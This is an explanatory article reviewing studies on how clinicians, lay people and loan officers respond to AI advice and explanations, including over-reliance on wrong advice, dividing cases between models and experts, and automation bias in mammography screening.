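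### Lay people judging moles

The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, in which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a model that classified 10 of them correctly. Some saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation.

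| Lay people saw | Change in accuracy when model was right | Change when model was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a format raised accuracy when the advice was right, the more it lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the model was wrong. At those rates, the explanation would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 58% of the time.

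The extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.035). The four formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

The explanations came from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, but the predictions came from a separate image classifier that the researchers had trained. GPT-4V therefore had no access to the reasons for a prediction and could only look for features that fitted it, though it rarely invented features. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation mentioned the mole's asymmetry, which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma but can also occur in unusual moles.

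Experts who check an explanation's claims one at a time may still miss an error. Every claim could pass the check while the explanation misleads by leaving out evidence against its conclusion. A dermatologist might know what is missing, but most people with a worrying mole wouldn't.

A more recent experiment outside medicine also found that explanations made people more willing to follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75% of the time. People who saw written explanations made more accurate decisions overall, but they also followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

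Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement, which might have prompted a second look, had no effect on decisions.

### Doctors reading chest X-rays

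Doctors might be harder to persuade than lay people because they know more about what an explanation should contain. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays and said whether they agreed with a finding suggested by an AI model, such as pneumonia. They saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. The advice was right 70% of the time.

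Written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI's advice. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall. The trial is much better evidence that explanations can persuade doctors than one that only compares explanations with each other, because it included a group that received advice without an explanation.

The model first chose a label and then generated text to explain it, in language learned from real radiology reports. Three experienced radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were more likely to be misled, as when the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. Poor explanations helped participants spot wrong advice, but also made them less likely to accept correct advice.

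Participants in the trial by Kayser and colleagues responded to the quality of an explanation, unlike the radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues. Responding to quality helps only if a model's explanations get worse when its advice does. Kayser and colleagues picked their cases to include explanations of every quality, so their trial can't show how often a model in normal use would pair a good explanation with bad advice.

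### Boxes or typical cases

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two types of explanation in a trial with 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. One group saw local explanations, which put a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw global explanations, which set the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

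Each physician read eight chest X-rays, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. They opened each image before seeing the advice, and could then accept, edit or reject it. The AI tool was fictional, and radiologists had prepared both the advice and the explanations, so the boxes beside wrong advice were probably tidier than a real model's.

| Physicians' correct diagnoses | Local explanation | Global explanation |
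|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

The 7.5-point advantage of local explanations on right advice is statistically reliable (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons), but their 2.5-point disadvantage on wrong advice is not (p = 0.39). A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on wrong advice between about 11 points worse and 6 points better. The true uncertainty is greater because each physician contributed several answers.

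The researchers found a clearer sign of persuasion in how quickly physicians decided. Their measure of "simple trust" combined physicians' agreement with the advice and their speed, and it was higher for local explanations even when the advice was wrong. But a box also takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, so physicians who agreed quickly were not necessarily careless.

Every physician in the trial saw one of the two types of explanation, and none saw the advice alone. The trial therefore can't show whether either type made wrong advice more convincing than it would have been without an explanation.

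Accuracy of around 25% with wrong advice looks alarming, but in many studies accuracy is low partly because models make mistakes on hard cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians who received wrong advice, with or without heatmaps, were about as inaccurate as physicians who had no AI help on those cases. The Johns Hopkins researchers avoided this problem by randomly pairing the same X-rays with right or wrong advice. On an image of a dislocated joint between the collarbone and breastbone, all 75 physicians who saw right advice with a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw wrong advice with a box. This gap overstates the harm done by the wrong advice, because right advice gives physicians the answer.

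### Heatmaps over the wrong part of the body

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot faulty models, and clinicians want explanations too. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. That figure alone doesn't show whether the explanations caused them to trust the diagnoses.

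Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a more direct test, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They built deliberately biased models with heatmaps that should have revealed the biases. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, where pneumonia would be.

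The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw the model's advice with heatmaps and 231 saw it without. Everyone read two cases without the model to set a baseline, then six with its advice. The advice was biased in three of those six, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

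Baseline accuracy was 73%. The other results below are from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, mostly by leading them to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaws to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the advice.

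Clinicians did slightly better with heatmaps in both rows, so the trial doesn't show that explanations make errors convincing. It supports the milder claim that explanations don't help clinicians notice errors. Like the heatmaps centred on chest drains, these accurately showed what the model relied on, and what it relied on was implausible. Such heatmaps ought to be the most useful kind for catching a bad model.

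To use such a heatmap, though, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies over bone, work out that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model has little evidence of pneumonia. Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to check for such bias. Radiologists might have done better, since the participants mainly treated patients rather than reading scans.

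### Were the primary care physicians resilient?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task than the one they gave lay people. The physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing between two options. The model was right about 79% of the time.

The preprint's abstract describes experienced physicians as "resilient, benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy". "Benefiting" is too strong, because when the advice was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by only about 0 to 2 points, whichever explanation they saw. Resilience is also hard to establish from these numbers, because the physicians' first diagnosis without the model was correct only 11.5% of the time, which left their accuracy little room to fall. A physician who would have wrongly diagnosed eczema, but instead copied the model's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease,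 counts as unaffected.

A more informative measure would be how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues instead counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the model was right. That measure has the same weakness. Each physician saw an average of two or three cases with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and so looking deferential. Medical students looked more deferential than physicians on the same task, but they may have known less about skin disease.

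*Nature Medicine* published the final paper on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which repeats that wrong advice didn't reduce physicians' accuracy. News coverage also emphasized that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, as Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Accuracy rose 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

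Both figures were already in the preprint, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The 8.1-point gap isn't statistically significant either, since the preprint's interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. This evidence doesn't justify telling hospitals that explanations harm physicians' diagnoses.

If the gap is real, persuasion is an unlikely cause. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, so nearly all of the difference must come from cases where the model was right. That would mean the physicians used correct diagnoses less when a written explanation came with them, which is automation neglect. Perhaps they discounted good predictions because they found flaws in GPT-4V's text, as Kayser's participants did with poor explanations.

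### What defenders of explanations can reply

Defenders of explanations can point out that the strongest evidence of persuasion comes from people with the least relevant expertise. Lay people showed the full trade-off in Xu's experiment, and Kayser's participants were not radiologists. Even in the Johns Hopkins trial, 166 of the 220 physicians were residents, who are still in training.

Specialists have sometimes done better with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with advice alone, although 20 of them got worse. For the reasons given earlier, the average can rise even if explanations make experts less accurate when the advice is wrong. But if explanations mostly misled experts, we would not expect the average to rise.

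The format of an explanation also affects how often people follow wrong advice. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step text resembles human thinking, which makes it easier to treat a model as an authority and defer to it. They want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their output. Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they accept that such text doesn't necessarily increase deference. In one counterexample, the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer, and far more often with a list of five diagnoses.

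Showing examples may work better than highlighting features. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found the most consistently positive results for explanations based on examples or contrasts. One study with 10 participants reported better accuracy when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. But the study that the review ranks as its strongest evidence measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction, and higher trust is what worries the critics. In the mole experiment, showing similar images increased deference more than heatmaps did. Those images all carried the same label as the prediction, so they gave people no reason to doubt it.

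The kind of error probably matters too. In the Johns Hopkins trial, the advice falsely suggested pneumonia on one normal X-ray. Of the physicians shown a typical case beside it, 11 of 28 overcame the suggestion, compared with 6 of 28 shown a box. When the advice mistook a broken rib for a lump in the lung, 6 of 27 physicians gave the correct diagnosis with a box, compared with 2 of 31 with a typical case. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be wary of any single figure for how much an explanation misleads.

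The most common objection is that the advice in these studies was wrong far more often than a hospital would want from a model in routine use. It was wrong in a quarter of the Johns Hopkins cases, 30% of Kayser's, and half of the cases with a model in Jabbour's trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar point about a mammography trial in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and warns against applying that trial's figures directly to practice.

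The frequency of model errors in these trials is a weaker objection than it sounds. Frequent errors might make people suspicious, in which case the trials would understate how readily experts follow wrong advice from a model that is rarely wrong. A lower error rate does improve the average effect of explanations. If the model in Xu's experiment had been right 95% of the time and lay people had otherwise behaved the same way, written explanations would have raised their accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points over the prediction alone, compared with 2.9 points in the actual experiment. But when the advice was wrong, they would still have been 6.5 points less likely to get the right answer with the explanation than without it.

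## The case for dividing cases between model and expert

Experts reject some of a model's good advice and accept some of its bad advice, and explanations haven't reliably fixed either problem. Another approach is to let the model decide some cases by itself and have experts decide the rest without seeing its advice. Lenders already automate decisions for the highest and lowest scores, but underwriters still see the model's recommendation on the cases in between.

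Dividing cases between the model and the expert helps if each is better at some of them and someone can tell in advance which ones. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 chest X-rays, 700 of which the model classifies with high confidence.

| Right answers | Model alone | Expert alone | Expert with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident (700) | 665 | 616 | 644 |
| Model unsure (300) | 180 | 225 | 210 |
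| All (1,000) | 845 | 841 | 854 |

The model's advice raises the expert's total from 841 right answers to 854. But the hospital would get 890 if the model decided the cases it was confident about and an unaided expert decided the others, and the expert would have only 300 X-rays to read. Showing experts the advice is worthwhile only for cases in which it makes them more accurate than both the model and an unaided expert, and this example has no such cases.

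### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among real radiologists. The paper was revised in August 2026, but the model it tested, CheXpert, dates from 2019. CheXpert was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and estimates the probability of various findings from the image alone.

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. For the study, they read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In each of the four resulting conditions, radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability of a finding and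 said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

The researchers ran the experiment in three ways, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition | Nobody reads the same X-ray with and without AI |
| Repeated sessions | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats | Radiologists may remember a patient |
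| Immediate second look | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look might change the answer by itself |

Memory of earlier sessions probably mattered little. In the repeated sessions, radiologists moved towards the predictions on their screen, but not towards predictions they had seen in an earlier session.

No definitive test exists for most findings on a chest X-ray, so the reference standard was the judgement of five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. A finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale area where the lung should be full of air) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

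CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, it ranked the one with the finding higher 85% of the time. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but they were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer per patient. Before starting, they had seen information on its accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

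Clinical history did reduce the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, but only by 4%. Even that may slightly overstate the benefit, because the panel had read the same notes. A radiologist who sees what the panel saw is more likely to agree with it, whether or not the panel is right. Still, the result suggests that radiologists had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

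The average effect of AI was close to zero because it improved radiologists' assessments in some cases and worsened them in others. Radiologists did better when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was intermediate. Few X-rays had a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about confident positive predictions. Radiologists who had been unsure on their own also did better with the predictions, but those who had been confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent did worse.

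These results held up when the researchers changed the definition of the reference standard, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Extra information shouldn't make decisions worse on average if people use it correctly, because they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI predictions with their own readings.

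The correct method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is when the disease is present than when it is absent. You multiply the odds by this ratio to update them.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. An expert sees a shadow on the X-ray that has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the model's prediction, taken by itself, has a ratio of 6.

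| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After the expert's reading (× 4) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Adding the model as if it were independent (× 6) | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| Adding only what the model contributes beyond the expert (× 1.5) | 6 to 9 | 40% |

Multiplying by both 4 and 6 is correct only if the expert's reading and the model's prediction rest on separate evidence. But both are based on the same X-ray, and the prediction is high partly because of the shadow that the expert has already counted. If the prediction adds only a factor of 1.5 beyond what the expert saw, the right answer is 40%. Multiplying by both factors gives 73% because it counts the shadow twice.

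The researchers describe a radiologist's final opinion with the equation

log(final odds) = b·log(L) + d·log(E)

where E is the odds after the radiologist's own reading and L is the model's likelihood ratio. The weights b and d show how much the radiologist relies on each. Someone who used Bayes' rule perfectly would have b = d = 1, and would use only the model's additional contribution for L, which is 1.5 in the example. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist shows automation neglect. Using the full ratio of 6 is a separate mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

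Radiologists made both mistakes. In the version of the equation that fit best, they treated the model's prediction as entirely new evidence, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They double-counted shared evidence, but gave the model so little weight that the two errors sometimes nearly cancelled out. With these weights, the expert in the table would say 44%, close to the correct 40%.

In other cases the errors don't cancel. Suppose the same expert estimates 31% and the model's estimate is 20%. The model's estimate is twice the base rate, so on its own it would be a reason for more suspicion, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. But it already takes the same shadow into account and is lower than the expert's, so the right combined answer might be 25%. An expert with the estimated weights would instead go up to 38%.

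Agarwal and colleagues saw this in their data. When CheXpert's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Automation neglect alone can't explain this, because someone who merely gives the model too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough. If neglect were the only error, advice would help less than it could but would not do harm.

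The researchers estimate that treating the AI's prediction as new evidence would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, AI increased their average distance from the panel's answer by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the typical distance was 0.22. In another 25.1% of readings, where radiologists would move the right way without overshooting, AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining half, where they might overshoot, AI increased the distance by 0.032. These effects nearly cancel out, which is consistent with the overall result of almost no change.

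The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and the answers they treated as correct come from a machine learning model fitted to the panel's opinions. The weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied widely, and 48% of them improved with AI. The explanation is therefore less certain than the finding it explains, that uncertain predictions made radiologists worse.

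### Which X-rays should go to whom

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the work. For each possible prediction, their rule compares three options (the model alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with AI) and picks the one with the lowest

m·V + C

V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed findings. The radiologists' decisions implied that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss. The dollar cost of a miss is m. C is the cost of the reader's time, which is about $10 per patient for a radiologist and nothing for the model.

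For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, but never more than 51%. Even if radiologists' time were free, the model should decide the rest, because it is more accurate on them. Radiologists should read most of their cases without seeing the model's prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, the most accurate division would reduce harmful errors and save $4.90 of the $10 cost per case.

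The rule follows from the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, it would be best to show them the model's predictions in most cases whenever a miss was expensive. Even then, if a miss cost $10,000, the model should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologists would only confirm its decisions in those cases.

A hospital could also ask radiologists for their own probabilities and use a formula to combine them with the model's. In the experiment's data, such a formula ranked pairs of X-rays correctly 88% of the time, compared with 85% for CheXpert alone. But radiologists who knew about the formula might exaggerate their opinions to have more influence on the result.

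The experiment did not test the allocation rule on patients. The rule also handles one finding at a time, whereas an X-ray may show several. If a radiologist still has to check the image for a broken rib, letting the model decide about opacity saves little time. The rule also doesn't account for which radiologist is on duty, although about a fifth of the radiologists were more accurate than the model. A hospital with unusually good chest radiologists should give them more of the cases.

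The exact shares are already out of date. A more accurate model should take more cases, and one that could read the clinical notes would remove an advantage that radiologists had in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their conclusion holds for generative AI. Some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in a fact-checking study and concluded that there was little to gain from showing people the AI's predictions (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025).

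A larger body of research partly supports dividing cases between model and expert. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were the more accurate of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

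These comparisons use overall averages, so they don't test whether dividing cases would have done better. They also include many tasks unlike expert review, and models from before mid-2023. A good team of model and expert can still do better than either alone. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, evaluators with detailed records and explanations improved on an accurate model, and a lender that had divided those cases between model and evaluator would have missed that gain.

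### Telling the expert less

Many lenders can't leave cases to a model, because the law or their own policy requires a person to decide. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) looked for a way to help human decision-makers use the model better. They recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, with an average of 12 years' experience, to decide on past applications to the lender Home Credit.

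After some practice, each specialist decided 50 applications, ten in each of five conditions. In one condition, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. In the other three, they saw the application with a message saying only whether that estimate was above a threshold, set at 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

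| Specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Model's full estimate | 69.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 66.6% |

With the 50% threshold, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full estimate and 6 points more accurate than with no help, and both gains were statistically significant. They were also about three seconds faster per application than with the full estimate.

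The message can help because it groups weak and strong recommendations together. Imagine a specialist who averages their own estimate with the model's, but gives their own twice the weight. They think an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and the model's estimate is 55%. The weighted average is 45%, so they refuse. Now suppose they see only that the model's estimate is above 50%, and they know that such applicants repay 80% of the time. The weighted average becomes 53%, so they approve. If the specialist has no information that the model lacks, approval is the right decision.

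Hiding the number can also do harm. Suppose the specialist's own estimate is 30% and the model's is 95%. A specialist who sees the model's estimate reaches a weighted average of 52% and approves the application, while one who sees only the message "above 50%" reaches 47% and refuses it. Whether the message helps overall depends on how many applicants of each kind there are, so it has to be tested.

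The threshold matters too. The messages at 30% and 70% worked no better than the full estimate, so simplicity alone did not produce the gain. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best threshold is usually close to the point where a lender using the model alone would start approving loans. That point was 50% in the experiment because both kinds of mistake cost the same. A lender that loses $400 on a default and earns $100 on a repaid loan should set the threshold near an 80% chance of repayment.

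This experiment is more a test of how to get people to follow a good model than of how to combine two kinds of knowledge, because the specialists had no facts that the model lacked. The model alone would have been right 82% of the time, and even the best message closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between the model and specialists who saw the full estimate. A loan officer who had met the applicant might lose more by not seeing the full estimate, which would help them judge whether what they learned at the meeting should change the decision.

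According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, however, the fact-checking study mentioned above found that simplified advice was no better than showing the full prediction. When the specialists could choose what to see for their last decisions, 69 wanted the full estimate, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI at all.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated that setting a separate threshold for each specialist, based on their past decisions, would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. They registered a second experiment to test this, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), in which half of the 200 to 300 loan staff would get personal thresholds. The experiment was due to finish in June 2025, but the registry entry lists no results, so the 2.5 points remain a prediction.

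### MASAI's final results

The MASAI trial tested a milder form of division on a much larger scale. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram, or two if the software gave it the top score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The model therefore never cleared a woman by itself. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

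*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for almost 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
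| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to check that AI-supported screening was not much worse than ordinary double reading, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. AI-supported screening met that standard, with an interval cancer rate 0.88 times that of double reading and a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit. The 12% reduction reported in headlines could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues present those counts only descriptively.

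The reduction in work is much clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading and the programme found 29% more cancers. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for the reduced workload alone, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it.

The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Going by the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused symptoms. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes,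 but two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell which cancers belong to which group.

MASAI also complicates the argument for keeping model and expert apart. Its radiologists saw the software's marks on suspicious areas while they read, so their judgments were not independent of the model. These marks differ from CheXpert's probabilities, which did not improve average performance, and may help more. The trial introduced the marks and the new allocation of readers together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The trial supports letting a model decide where experts spend their time, but it gives no reason to hide the model's output from them.

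### Separate roles

In a July 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the experiment with CheXpert, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a broader separation between AI and radiologists. They proposed three ways to divide the work, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). AI could go first, for example by summarizing the patient's records for the radiologist. The radiologist could go first and leave AI to draft the report. Or the hospital could allocate cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest.

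Rajpurkar complains that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Giving the AI and the radiologist separate tasks spares radiologists some of these judgments, but a radiologist who relies on an AI summary of a patient's records still has to trust that it left out nothing important. Rajpurkar and Topol propose the division as a framework for pilot studies, and they want hospitals to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes before settling on any version.

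### Law, responsibility and practice

European rules on automated decisions and human oversight limit how far a lender or hospital can hand cases to a model. American lenders also have reasons to keep people involved. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, a lender that can't explain a model's refusal will find it harder to defend against a discrimination claim. Lenders also remain liable for loans that break the rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages, even if those companies' own software recommended approval.

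A rule that only decides who reviews a case can also be challenged in court. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a class action accusing Wells Fargo of breaking fair-lending laws with a credit-scoring algorithm. The bank argued that the algorithm only sorts applications by risk, so that more experienced staff get the riskier ones. But if applicants from one group were more often sent to a slower or stricter review, the sorting itself could put them at a disadvantage.

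Responsibility is harder to assign when no expert has seen the case. If a model clears an X-ray by itself and misses a tumour, the patient has no radiologist to ask what went wrong. The hospital or the software company would have to accept liability in advance. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that AI systems should earn a clinical certificate, perhaps from independent bodies, because the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't normally assess how software fits into a hospital's work. Defenders of dividing cases can answer that a radiologist's sign-off doesn't protect patients much if the radiologist would do better by copying the model. MASAI avoids most of this problem because a radiologist was still responsible for every scan.

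Experts may also lose practice. If a model takes all the easy cases, trainees will see few normal X-rays and may not learn how much healthy lungs vary. One answer is to change the arrangement as needed. In an example from RSNA, a trauma centre lets AI read overnight chest X-rays first but has the doctor read first when teaching residents. Dividing cases could even protect some skills, because experts who read cases without advice keep practising unaided judgment, unlike radiologists who always work with a heatmap on the screen.

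Dividing cases also changes the mix that experienced readers see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and a model clears 500 of them, including five it gets wrong. The radiologists then read the other 500, of which 95, or 19%, show the disease, almost twice the usual 10%. If they don't adjust, they will be too slow to suspect disease. They also know that these cases were difficult for the model, which may affect how they read them. Agarwal and colleagues measured radiologists' performance on an ordinary mix of patients, so their rule doesn't account for these changes.

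Finally, no expert will catch the model's mistakes on the cases it decides alone, unless the hospital sends a random sample of them for review. The sample would also show whether the model still read those cases more accurately than the experts. At $10 a reading, checking one in twenty would add 50 cents to the average cost of an automated case.

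## Whether experts notice wrong advice, and how review procedure changes that

Dividing cases keeps some of the model's advice away from experts, but they often fail to notice when the advice they do see is wrong. In a British study from 2026, experienced mammogram readers overlooked most of the cancers that the software had missed, including many they had found when reading without it. Changing the review procedure can help, but every procedure has drawbacks, and the evidence for most of them is limited.

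### Fourteen missed cancers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice. They read them first on their own and six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The team, led from the University of Nottingham, published the full study in *Radiology* in July.

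The researchers chose scans on which the software was often wrong. The software missed the cancer in 14 scans, marked something harmless on 14 normal scans, and was right about the other 32, 26 of which showed cancer. The table gives the median reader's results on the 28 scans with wrong advice.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of the 14 the software missed | 71% | 39% |
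| Normal scans cleared, of the 14 the software marked | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers without the software, but only 5 or 6 with it. Readers also cleared more of the normal scans, even though the software had marked them.

Both changes could partly reflect a general drop in readers' willingness to recall women. Two-thirds of the scans showed cancer, compared with under 1% in ordinary screening, and readers working without the software wanted to recall 11 of the 14 normal scans. Everyone did the unaided round first and may have been more relaxed in the second, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of a second attempt.

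The software does seem to have played a part. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' eye movements changed only when the software's advice was wrong. On the cancers it had missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, which Taib and colleagues interpret as a less thorough search. But over a 25-second reading the difference is less than one pause, which seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Some readers probably looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

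The AI often gave its false alarms low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on the scan without AI, but only two did so with AI. A score of 10% probably reassured them, so the study provides little evidence of how readers would respond to a false alarm with a high score.

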